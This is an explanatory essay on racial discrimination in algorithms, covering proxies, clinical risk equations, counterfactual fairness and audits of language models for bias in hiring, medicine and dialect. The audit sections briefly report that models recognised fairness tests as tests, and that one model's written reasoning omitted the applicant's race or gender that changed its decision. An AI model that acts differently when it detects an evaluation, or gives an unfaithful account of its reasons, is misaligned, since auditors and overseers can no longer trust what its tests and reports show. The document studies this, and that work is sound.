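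One can also judge a feature by its effect, as in a claim of disparate impact. This account does not need to explain why the feature and race are linked, but it makes so many features suspect that judging them depends almost entirely on what counts as a justification. Hellman instead looks at history and counts a feature as a proxy if past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does.

Any good account of discrimination by proxy should include redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods because Black people lived there. Accounts based on intent, effect or history all include it. The test of predictive power may not, because a postcode also reflects wealth and would probably help to predict default even among people of the same race. This serious weakness suggests that the test identifies one kind of proxy and should not serve as the definition.

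Commuting distance is a harder case. An employer might prefer applicants who live nearby because they are less likely to quit, with no thought of race. If that is true of workers of every race, distance also passes the test of predictive power. But in a segregated city, it may exclude many Black applicants. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examine a similar problem with rides to court. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more. In a simulation with equal numbers of Black and white defendants and a fixed budget, the plan that got the most people to court added 730 appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black defendants. Giving them half of the rides still added 710. A city might well accept 20 fewer appearances to divide the rides equally, and it can make that choice without settling whether distance is a proxy for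 race.

Credit history records how a person handled earlier debts, so it should predict repayment for reasons other than race. But past refusals by lenders help explain who has a thin file, so on Hellman's account credit history is partly a proxy for race. Banning its use would hurt some Black applicants too, because those with good records would lose their best evidence that they repay.

The accounts disagree partly because they fit different complaints. Intent matters for disparate treatment, and effect for disparate impact.

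### Why deleting race changes so little

Features that each reveal little about a person's race can reveal much more in combination. Suppose that 10% of applicants are Black and the rest are white, and that four features are each twice as common among Black applicants but unrelated to each other within each group. The odds that an applicant with all four features is Black are then 16 to 9 (1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 to 9), or a 64% chance. A model with hundreds of features may therefore sort people largely by race even without using their postcodes.

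Facebook once let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages users engaged with rather than from their stated race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the option to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian people from housing ads. Facebook withdrew the option, but Benthall and Haynes report that other researchers showed advertisers could still discriminate on the platform.

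A developer could also delete every feature correlated with race, but a lender that gave up income and debts would have little left to predict repayment with. Deleting features also would not fix a biased target. The health-cost software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, used spending to measure need.

### Arguments over race-blind design

People can support race-blind design without believing that it removes race's influence. They may hold that nobody should be treated worse because of their race, even if using race improves a prediction. The law also limits the use of race in many decisions. In medicine, supporters also worry that scores that use race will encourage the belief that races are biologically different, stigmatise patients or reduce their trust. Racial categories are also crude. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*,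 point out that one kidney equation grouped patients from several countries under the label "Black", although it is unclear whether the label means the same thing in France as in the United States.

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, reaches the opposite conclusion, drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's work on how neutral-sounding ideas make racial inequality look reasonable. For example, people may appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract, ignore who lacked opportunities in the past, and then describe any correction as preferential treatment. They may also treat segregated neighbourhoods as natural, although discriminatory housing policies helped to create them. This is a strong argument against ignoring race entirely, but a weaker one for putting race into a model, since a lender can leave race out of its model and still use it to check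 the results.

The argument for using race as an input rests mainly on accuracy. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, treats race as information that can improve predictions about a patient's health. He does not think doctors need to show that race causes illness before using it. He knows of no research on how many patients object to this use of race, and suggests that even those who do might accept it if the health benefits were large enough.

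### Diabetes: large errors with small costs

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk with a race-blind model that used only age and body mass index (BMI). It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, but the true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the true rate was 1.3%. Since screening is worthwhile from about 1.5%, the model would wrongly rule out screening for the first patient and recommend it for the second. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that should benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would be screened when they would be better off without it. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients.

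Adding race largely corrected the scores. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that adding other facts, including family history, income and health insurance, did not. They then asked how much the errors matter to patients. They counted the cost of one screening as 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes as 70, so the expected net benefit of screening someone is

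70 × risk − 1

For the Asian patient with a 2% risk, this comes to 0.4, or $40 if a screening costs $100 in money and inconvenience. Screening the white patient with a 1.3% risk would lose about $9. Most people, including 97% of Black patients, get the same recommendation from either model. Using race is worth about $1.50 per person on average, with nearly $8 for Asian patients and about 4 cents for Black patients. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues conclude that gains this small may not justify using race if it has other drawbacks, such as lower trust in medicine.

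### Kidneys: a multiplier that delayed transplants

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Mohottige and colleagues trace how race entered the calculation. An equation from 1999 multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21. Its 2009 successor used 1.159, because Black participants' measured filtration was on average 15.9% higher than other participants' at the same creatinine level, age and sex. The 1999 researchers had suggested that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine, but the studies they cited had poorly chosen samples and unreliable measures of muscle.

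In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, and it gives an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race, the white patient qualifies. The Black patient's estimate is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse.

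A task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, which laboratories could use from 2021. A policy that followed in January 2023 required transplant programmes to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral calculation, and backdate their waiting time (SRTR, 2024).

The newest evidence comes from a March 2026 study of 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, summarised by HealthDay (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for lost time, a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then declined slowly. Of those who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

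Each kidney can go to only one candidate, so the additional transplants for Black candidates might have meant fewer for others. If each had replaced a transplant for someone else, the rate for everyone else would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study instead estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Growth in the total number of transplants may have hidden some losses. The study also compared trends before and after the policy, without random assignment, so other changes in early 2023 could have contributed to the increase.

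Many Black candidates received no credit. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year. Some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test to correct. Others had tests their hospital couldn't find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

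### What separates the two cases

The simplest explanation would be that race made the diabetes score more accurate and the kidney equation less accurate. Researchers dispute the second part, though news reports on the kidney policy generally assume it. Coots, Linn and colleagues argue that the old equations were largely accurate for Black patients, and that estimates without race tend to underestimate their kidney function. Mohottige and colleagues respond with studies from Africa and Europe in which the race multiplier overestimated Black patients' kidney function.

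Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled studies that compared estimates with direct measurements. Race-based equations tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function. But without the multiplier, the 2009 equation underestimated it by 12.3 units in one small group of potential kidney donors. In a British study of diabetic kidney disease, *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*, the newer race-free equation underestimated Black patients' function by 7.6 units and overestimated South Asian patients' by 7.5. Most of these figures are averages over people with a wide range of kidney function, so they do not establish which equation was better near 20, the level that mattered for transplants.

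A clearer difference is that kidney doctors can measure something better than race, a blood substance called cystatin C, which depends less on diet and muscle than creatinine does. In the pooled studies, estimates based on cystatin C alone, without race, were off by an average of 0.5 units for Black patients and 0.1 for others. The diabetes researchers found no such substitute among the facts they tried. Manski argues more generally that race might become irrelevant to a prediction if doctors knew enough about a patient's DNA and environment.

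The two cases also differ in scarcity. Anyone who would benefit from diabetes screening can have it, so the patients whom the score misjudges are usually those for whom screening makes little difference. Kidneys are rationed, and someone just above the cut-off may badly need one. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found only small gains from using race in the diabetes score, but expected larger ones where resources are scarce. They estimate that if the country could screen only the riskiest half of adults for diabetes, using race would help minority patients about ten times as much. A calibration check doesn't measure how much a score's errors harm patients. The race-blind diabetes score would fail the check even though it does most patients little harm, and the old kidney equation, which affected years of waiting, might pass.

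Scarcity makes errors more serious, but it is not a reason to include or exclude race. If the old kidney equation was accurate, removing race puts some Black patients ahead of white patients whose kidneys are worse. Coots, Linn and colleagues accept that policymakers might choose this, but want them to do so openly, through the kidney allocation rules. Doctors also use the estimate to diagnose disease and choose treatments, so an estimate that is too low could lead to unnecessary treatment. There is a reason to adjust the allocation rules even if the estimate is right. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, so patients with the same filtration rate today may not have the same need for a transplant.

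## Race as a cause: counterfactual tests of discrimination

Race may affect a model's result even if the model leaves race out. Alicia's lender never learned her race, but she may still suspect that she would have got the loan if she were white, which is a claim about cause and effect. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying idea that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if a decision maker treats her worse than others and her race is the cause. On the usual reading, her race is the cause if the decision maker would have treated her better had only her race been different.

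US courts have used a similar test. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, cites *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, according to Phenomenal World (2019). The court in that case asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had stayed the same. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for "but-for" causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. But the main federal statute on job discrimination also covers cases in which race was one motivating factor among others, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*.

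Audit studies run the counterfactual test as an experiment. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés and randomly gave them white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, or Black-sounding ones, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Random assignment made the two sets of résumés equally strong on average, so the gap had to come from the names. Employers also responded more to the quality of a résumé when the name sounded white.

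The economists needed separate evidence that the names signaled race. According to Weinberger (2023) in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, they consulted birth certificates and surveyed people about how they perceived each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names but which respondents did not perceive as Black. A name may also suggest social class, and Weinberger concedes that changing such a signal cannot by itself separate the effect of race from that of class.

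Researchers now run similar tests on language models, but such a test would reveal little about Alicia's lender. The lender's model has no field for her race or name, so changing either would leave her score at 0.12. If race affected the score, it did so earlier, for example by making it harder for her to build a credit history.

### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a test that includes these earlier effects. Under this test, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. A simplified version of one of their examples, about neighbourhoods and arrests, shows how the test works.

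Suppose a completely segregated city has the catch rates of the earlier arrest example, 75% of offences in Black neighbourhoods and 50% in white ones. A risk tool gives defendants two points for each past arrest and one more point if they live in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Arrows show what affects what:

Race → Neighbourhood

Neighbourhood → Arrests ← Conduct

Neighbourhood → Score ← Arrests

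Marcus is Black and has three arrests, so he scores 7. To find his score had he been white, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Infer what the records don't show. Three arrests at a 75% catch rate imply four offences.
2. Change his race to white, which moves him to a white neighbourhood.
3. Recalculate everything that follows. Four offences at a 50% catch rate lead to two arrests, for a score of 4.

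The tool is not counterfactually fair to Marcus, although it never uses his race. In practice an analyst can only estimate his conduct, so the formal definition compares probabilities:

Pr(score would be y if Black | Marcus's actual record) = Pr(score would be y if white | Marcus's actual record), for every y

Kusner and colleagues prove that a score meets this condition if it depends only on things that race does not affect. A tool that gave two points for each inferred offence would give Marcus 8 in both worlds. Under the assumptions in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the condition amounts to statistical parity among people with the same hidden trait, which here means that Black and white defendants with the same conduct should have the same distribution of scores. An auditor can also count how many decisions flip when race changes, as *Counterfactual Fairness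 with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes.

A developer may need to use race to meet the condition. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If the model includes race, it can give less weight to a red car when the driver's race helps explain the choice.

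### Which paths count as unfair

This definition rules out every effect of race on the score. Path-specific versions allow some effects and forbid others, depending on how they reach the score. In Marcus's case, the verdict depends on that choice:

| Effects of race that count as unfair | Marcus's actual score | His score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of race by the tool | 7 | 7 |
| The point for his neighbourhood | 7 | 6 |
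| The extra arrest from heavier policing | 7 | 5 |
| Both neighbourhood effects | 7 | 4 |

Someone who holds a software vendor responsible only for what its tool does with the records might object to the point for neighbourhood but accept the arrests, while someone judging the whole system, including the police, would object to both. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) similarly divides the link between race and a recidivism score into a direct effect, an indirect effect through prior record, and a spurious association that race does not cause. Such calculations can show how large each effect is, but not whether it is fair.

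### What causal tests gain, and what they assume

Causal tests can distinguish between unequal policing and unequal offending as explanations of the earlier arrest figures, which no fairness metric could do. Suppose a path-specific test allowed for racial differences in conduct but not in policing. A score based on arrests would fail that test if unequal policing explained the figures and pass if unequal offending did.

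The test also applies to each individual. A tool that treated half of Black defendants much worse because of their race, and the other half much better, could show no effect on average, but it would not be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues also argue that the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values loses its importance. If race affects the recorded outcome, they would base decisions only on the part of that outcome that race does not affect. The impossibility theorems still hold, but this argument gives developers a reason to aim for something other than those two metrics.

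The counterfactual test requires someone to supply the causal model. If police in fact caught 75% of offences everywhere, Marcus's three arrests would still imply four offences, but he would also have had three arrests as a white man. His score would then fall only from 7 to 6. Arrest records alone aren't enough to determine which model is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable would not determine the equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

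Their own demonstration depends on a strong assumption of this kind, that students' "knowledge" does not depend on race. They used data on 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for a model using race, sex, entrance exam scores and earlier grades, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.929 for a counterfactually fair model based on each student's estimated knowledge. The loss of accuracy is small, but if unequal schools had left some students knowing less, the counterfactually fair model would wrongly attribute the whole gap to the exams and grades.

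### The modularity problem

A deeper objection is that "Marcus, but white" may not describe a coherent comparison. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann have developed this objection in several papers. It runs roughly as follows, adapting the summary by Mossé and colleagues:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if a decision maker treats her worse than others and her race is the cause.
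2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an analyst can change it separately from the other variables.
3. Race is socially constructed, partly out of the features that the analyst would hold fixed, so it cannot change separately from them.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The requirement in premise 2 is called modularity. Each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, and an analyst must be able to alter one without changing the others. Otherwise, the analyst could not tell which change produced the result.

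According to Premise 3, race and many of its supposed effects are not separate things. This is different from a practical limit on experiments. Researchers can't ethically make people smoke, but they can still estimate what smoking does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the premise with Catholicism. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in papal infallibility. If these were separate mechanisms, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would keep its other effects. This is implausible, because such practices are constitutive of Catholicism, meaning part of what it is, rather than effects of it.

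Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. Pearl's analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. They reply that the association of men with mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, and part of why a preference for men is objectionable.

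They compare this with an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. She would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly. Rejecting people for their sex is a different kind of wrong because sex, unlike earlobe shape, affects people's education and careers. An analyst who removes those social patterns to isolate the effect of "sex alone" is left with a trait more like earlobe shape.

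Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies the argument to race. Suppose researchers give a Black applicant and a white applicant identical high school diplomas. Because of the history of segregated and neglected Black schools, an employer may interpret the same diploma differently for each applicant. The applicants then differ in more than race, even though their credentials are the same on paper.

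She accepts that audit studies can reveal discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response, not because the experiment isolates race. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges, as "coward" does. She considers an act discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a racial category in a morally objectionable way.

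Hu (2024) argues in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* that an algorithm that acts on certain statistical patterns is acting on race. On her "thick constructivist" account, a race is a social position that these patterns help to define. If segregated housing is one of them, a lender that uses postcodes is treating people according to race, whether or not it means to.

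This would make the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact less clear, as Kohler-Hausmann accepts. It is also very broad, since income and debts follow racial patterns too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think every decision based on a social category is wrong, but they do not say which moral theory would identify the wrongful ones. They therefore explain what the argument should be about without settling Alicia's case.

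### Perceptions and signals of race

Some researchers reply by trying to make a change of race easier to define. Kusner and colleagues treat it as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can alter. Both replies contradict the claim in premise 3 that the relevant changes cannot be separated. Kohler-Hausmann answers that altering one stick may change what the others mean.

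*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead rejects premise 2. It uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep all the causal mechanisms intact and trace a difference in race back to different starting conditions. An analyst therefore doesn't need to change race on its own.

The most common reply revises premise 1. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause is the decision maker's perception of race, not race itself. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race without changing the applicant, while holding fixed everything that happened before the employer formed that belief. This account fits the résumé experiment well but not the case of Alicia's lender, where no person or program forms a belief about her race.

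*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that the original problem returns even where someone perceives race. For example, a study might test whether prosecutors charge Black arrestees more often than white arrestees with the same income. If seeing a man as Black includes assuming that he is poor, holding perceived income fixed removes part of the effect of perceiving his race. The researchers might answer that only the remaining effect is discriminatory. That may be right, but it is a moral claim, and they need to defend it with moral arguments.

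Weinberger treats race as the cause but says that experimenters change its signals. He rejects the inference in premise 3 because, he argues, race can be socially constructed without consisting of the signs by which people recognise it. He compares race to a painting's authenticity. Social convention makes originals valuable, but being an original is still different from being labelled as one. A researcher could test whether authenticity affects price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery. Similarly, the résumé experiment changes the applicant's name to one he might plausibly have had if he were of another race.

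He also applies the idea to traffic stops. If police cannot see drivers' race at night, a larger racial disparity in stops during the day is evidence that they use race when they can see it.

Weinberger accepts that the method fails when there are too many signals to change. Academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a male actor copying Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a female actor copying Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that viewers had treated Clinton fairly, because people interpret a smile differently in a man. A better test might change the gestures too, but it is unclear where the changes should stop.

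Mossé and colleagues worry instead that if names, schools and neighbourhoods are all merely signals of race, race itself amounts to little more than appearance and ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that view, so Weinberger's reply may avoid the problem they raise by denying their account of race.

### Race as a higher-level cause

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the causal test and the idea that race consists partly of social facts. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it does so because the object is crimson or because the object is red. A detailed model would include crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one would include only red and blue.

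An "alignment" between the models maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is a good summary if changing a shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. For example, if an experimenter changes crimson to cyan, the bird stops pecking, and the simpler model gives the same result when red changes to blue.

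Race is related to a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position as the colour red is related to its shades. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so a causal model that included both colour and shade would violate modularity, the requirement that each variable can be changed independently. Redness can still cause a pigeon to peck, and we can represent this by putting colour and shade in separate models. Similarly, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé changes race by changing one of the things that make it up.

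Someone who gives this reply accepts premises 1 and 2 and agrees that race is socially constructed, but rejects the conclusion drawn in premise 3. That conclusion follows only if race and its constituents have to appear in the same model. The reply seems a good answer to the claim that causal models of discrimination are impossible in principle.

Whether race works enough like a colour is partly an empirical question. If the bird pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, "red" would explain its behaviour poorly. Similarly, changing the name on an application might lower the chance of a callback by three percentage points, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by one. The average "effect of race" would then be two points if the changes counted equally and 2.5 if the name counted three times as much. Mossé and colleagues accept that how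 to choose these weights, and how much inconsistency to tolerate, depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong.

Mossé and colleagues also account for the social meanings that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann emphasise. They call worse treatment of Alicia "attribute discrimination" when it would disappear if she were white, and "norm discrimination" when it would disappear if being Black did not carry its present social disadvantages. Both are causal, and Mossé and colleagues do not choose between them.

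### Choosing the comparison

People who agree on the but-for test can disagree about whom to compare. In *Bostock*, an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that he had suffered sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

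Deciding what belongs to a social category does not determine which comparison to use. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman attending job interviews in identical skirts. Mossé and colleagues point out that a researcher could regard dress as part of gender and still put both applicants in skirts, to learn how employers treat men who break the usual dress rules. Whether a lower job-offer rate for the man counts as sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear.

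The lender's model would give a white nurse with Alicia's income, postcode and credit history the same score of 0.12, and the lender would refuse her too. A white nurse whose family had never been turned away by lenders would have a longer credit history and a score of 0.08, and the lender would approve her. The first comparison bears on whether this lender treated Alicia worse because of her race, and the second on whether its decision carries forward earlier discrimination. Finding no difference in one comparison does not show that race made no difference. Mossé and colleagues argue that showing this would require testing every comparison that matters morally.

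## Racial bias tests on language models

Unlike the model that Alicia's lender uses, a language model can read an applicant's name, her college, her clubs and her writing style. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. To screen applicants, an employer's software might send it a job advertisement and a résumé and ask for a "yes" or "no" to an interview. The model calculates a probability for each answer, and the software can take the more likely one. Other uses leave more of the decision to people. A model might rank applicants for a recruiter, suggest pain relief to a doctor, or summarise a case file for an official who never reads the original.

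Error rates and calibration are hard to apply to these uses. Nobody trained a general-purpose language model to predict which nurses will do well at a particular hospital, so its "yes" is not a prediction of any recorded outcome. Selective labels are also a problem, as in lending. In medicine, pain has no objective marker, as Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, so no record can show how often a model underestimated it.

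### Changing the name and asking again

Researchers have therefore adapted the résumé experiment by putting a model in the employer's place. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, then compared the answers across 24,024 pairs.

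The gap in acceptance rates comes only from pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If race made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to human employers also found a gap of 2.1 points.

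Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one earlier model and did not compare training methods.

An average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Every decision that changed because of race would violate counterfactual fairness, though some of the 3,643 may instead reflect quirks of particular names.

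### Hiring results that depend on the prompt

Applicants have already sued Workday, a maker of AI screening software, but studies of language models in hiring differ even on which race the models favour. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants and acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request, and another in which a GPT model gave Black men lower scores. In their own test of five mostly older models, men's résumés consistently got higher salary estimates than women's, while racial gaps varied by model.

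Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding company details to a hiring prompt could create a racial gap in acceptance rates. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models they tested treated Black and white applicants almost alike. The researchers then kept the warning and added Meta's name, location and workplace culture. With these details, acceptance rates from Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

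The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that those phrases did not explain the gap's direction. Reading the models' reasoning did not help to detect the gap. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either one.

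Newer models appear less racially biased, at least with short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on the same job applications, credit files and emergency cases, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring decisions, the Black–white gap was 0.2 points, and the data make a gap much above half a point unlikely.

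This is good evidence about short prompts, where Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias, but it does not show what the newer models would do when given a company description and a strict hiring quota.

The models also identified obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them one résumé under four names, or four résumés that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models ranked all four applicants equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie between identical résumés therefore reveals little about how a model would rank real applicants. When the applicants had different qualifications, the models offered that explanation only 2% of the time. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

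Bias may also enter when a model summarises a résumé, before any decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism shifted slightly, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation where another model used the summaries to assess candidates, these shifts made decisions less stable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

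### Medicine: small gaps between patients, large gaps between models

US doctors have long undertreated pain in Black patients, so a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews gave 17 models six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or suggesting them with a name, and compared each version with one in which the patient was a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale.

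The results for opioids are less certain, since those from the clinician's cases are consistent with gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered one. The few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 points more often than white men when it reasoned before answering.

The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. Both models could pass a test that compares racial groups, even though they can hardly both be right.

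A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same, because many systems pick words partly at random. Young and Matthews measured this "noise floor" by repeating identical prompts. When they stated the patient's race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 19.3% of comparisons between different patients, only slightly more than the 17.9% of comparisons between identical prompts.

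Some tests can't detect a racial gap even if one exists. In a pilot version of one test, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so the test couldn't show whether they would otherwise rate pain differently by race.

Older audits found more bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The two results are compatible because a model can treat pain evenly and still make biased referrals. The study had no outcome data, so it is unclear whether more urgent care helped or harmed these patients.

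### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested dialect rather than names as a signal of race. They showed models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and Standard American English and had them predict what sort of person would write each one. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am", and others were unpaired.

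When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant", but the models' strongest associations with speakers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. These percentages do not predict real verdicts, since no court works this way, but they show that dialect alone could change a model's answer.

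Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-3.5's open stereotypes were more favourable, but its associations with dialect had barely changed. A test that only named a racial group would have shown the improvement and missed the associations that remained.

More recent models show the same split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts. The models called people with Black names hireable 3 percentage points more often than people with white names. But they called writers of African American English hireable 30 percentage points less often than writers of the same content in Standard American English. On each test, all 19 models leaned in the same direction. The dialect result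 comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, so the size of the gap may differ for other writing.

Törnberg's explanation is that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to earlier stages of training, where filters remove much African American English from the training text and the reward models that score a model's answers tend to prefer mainstream English.

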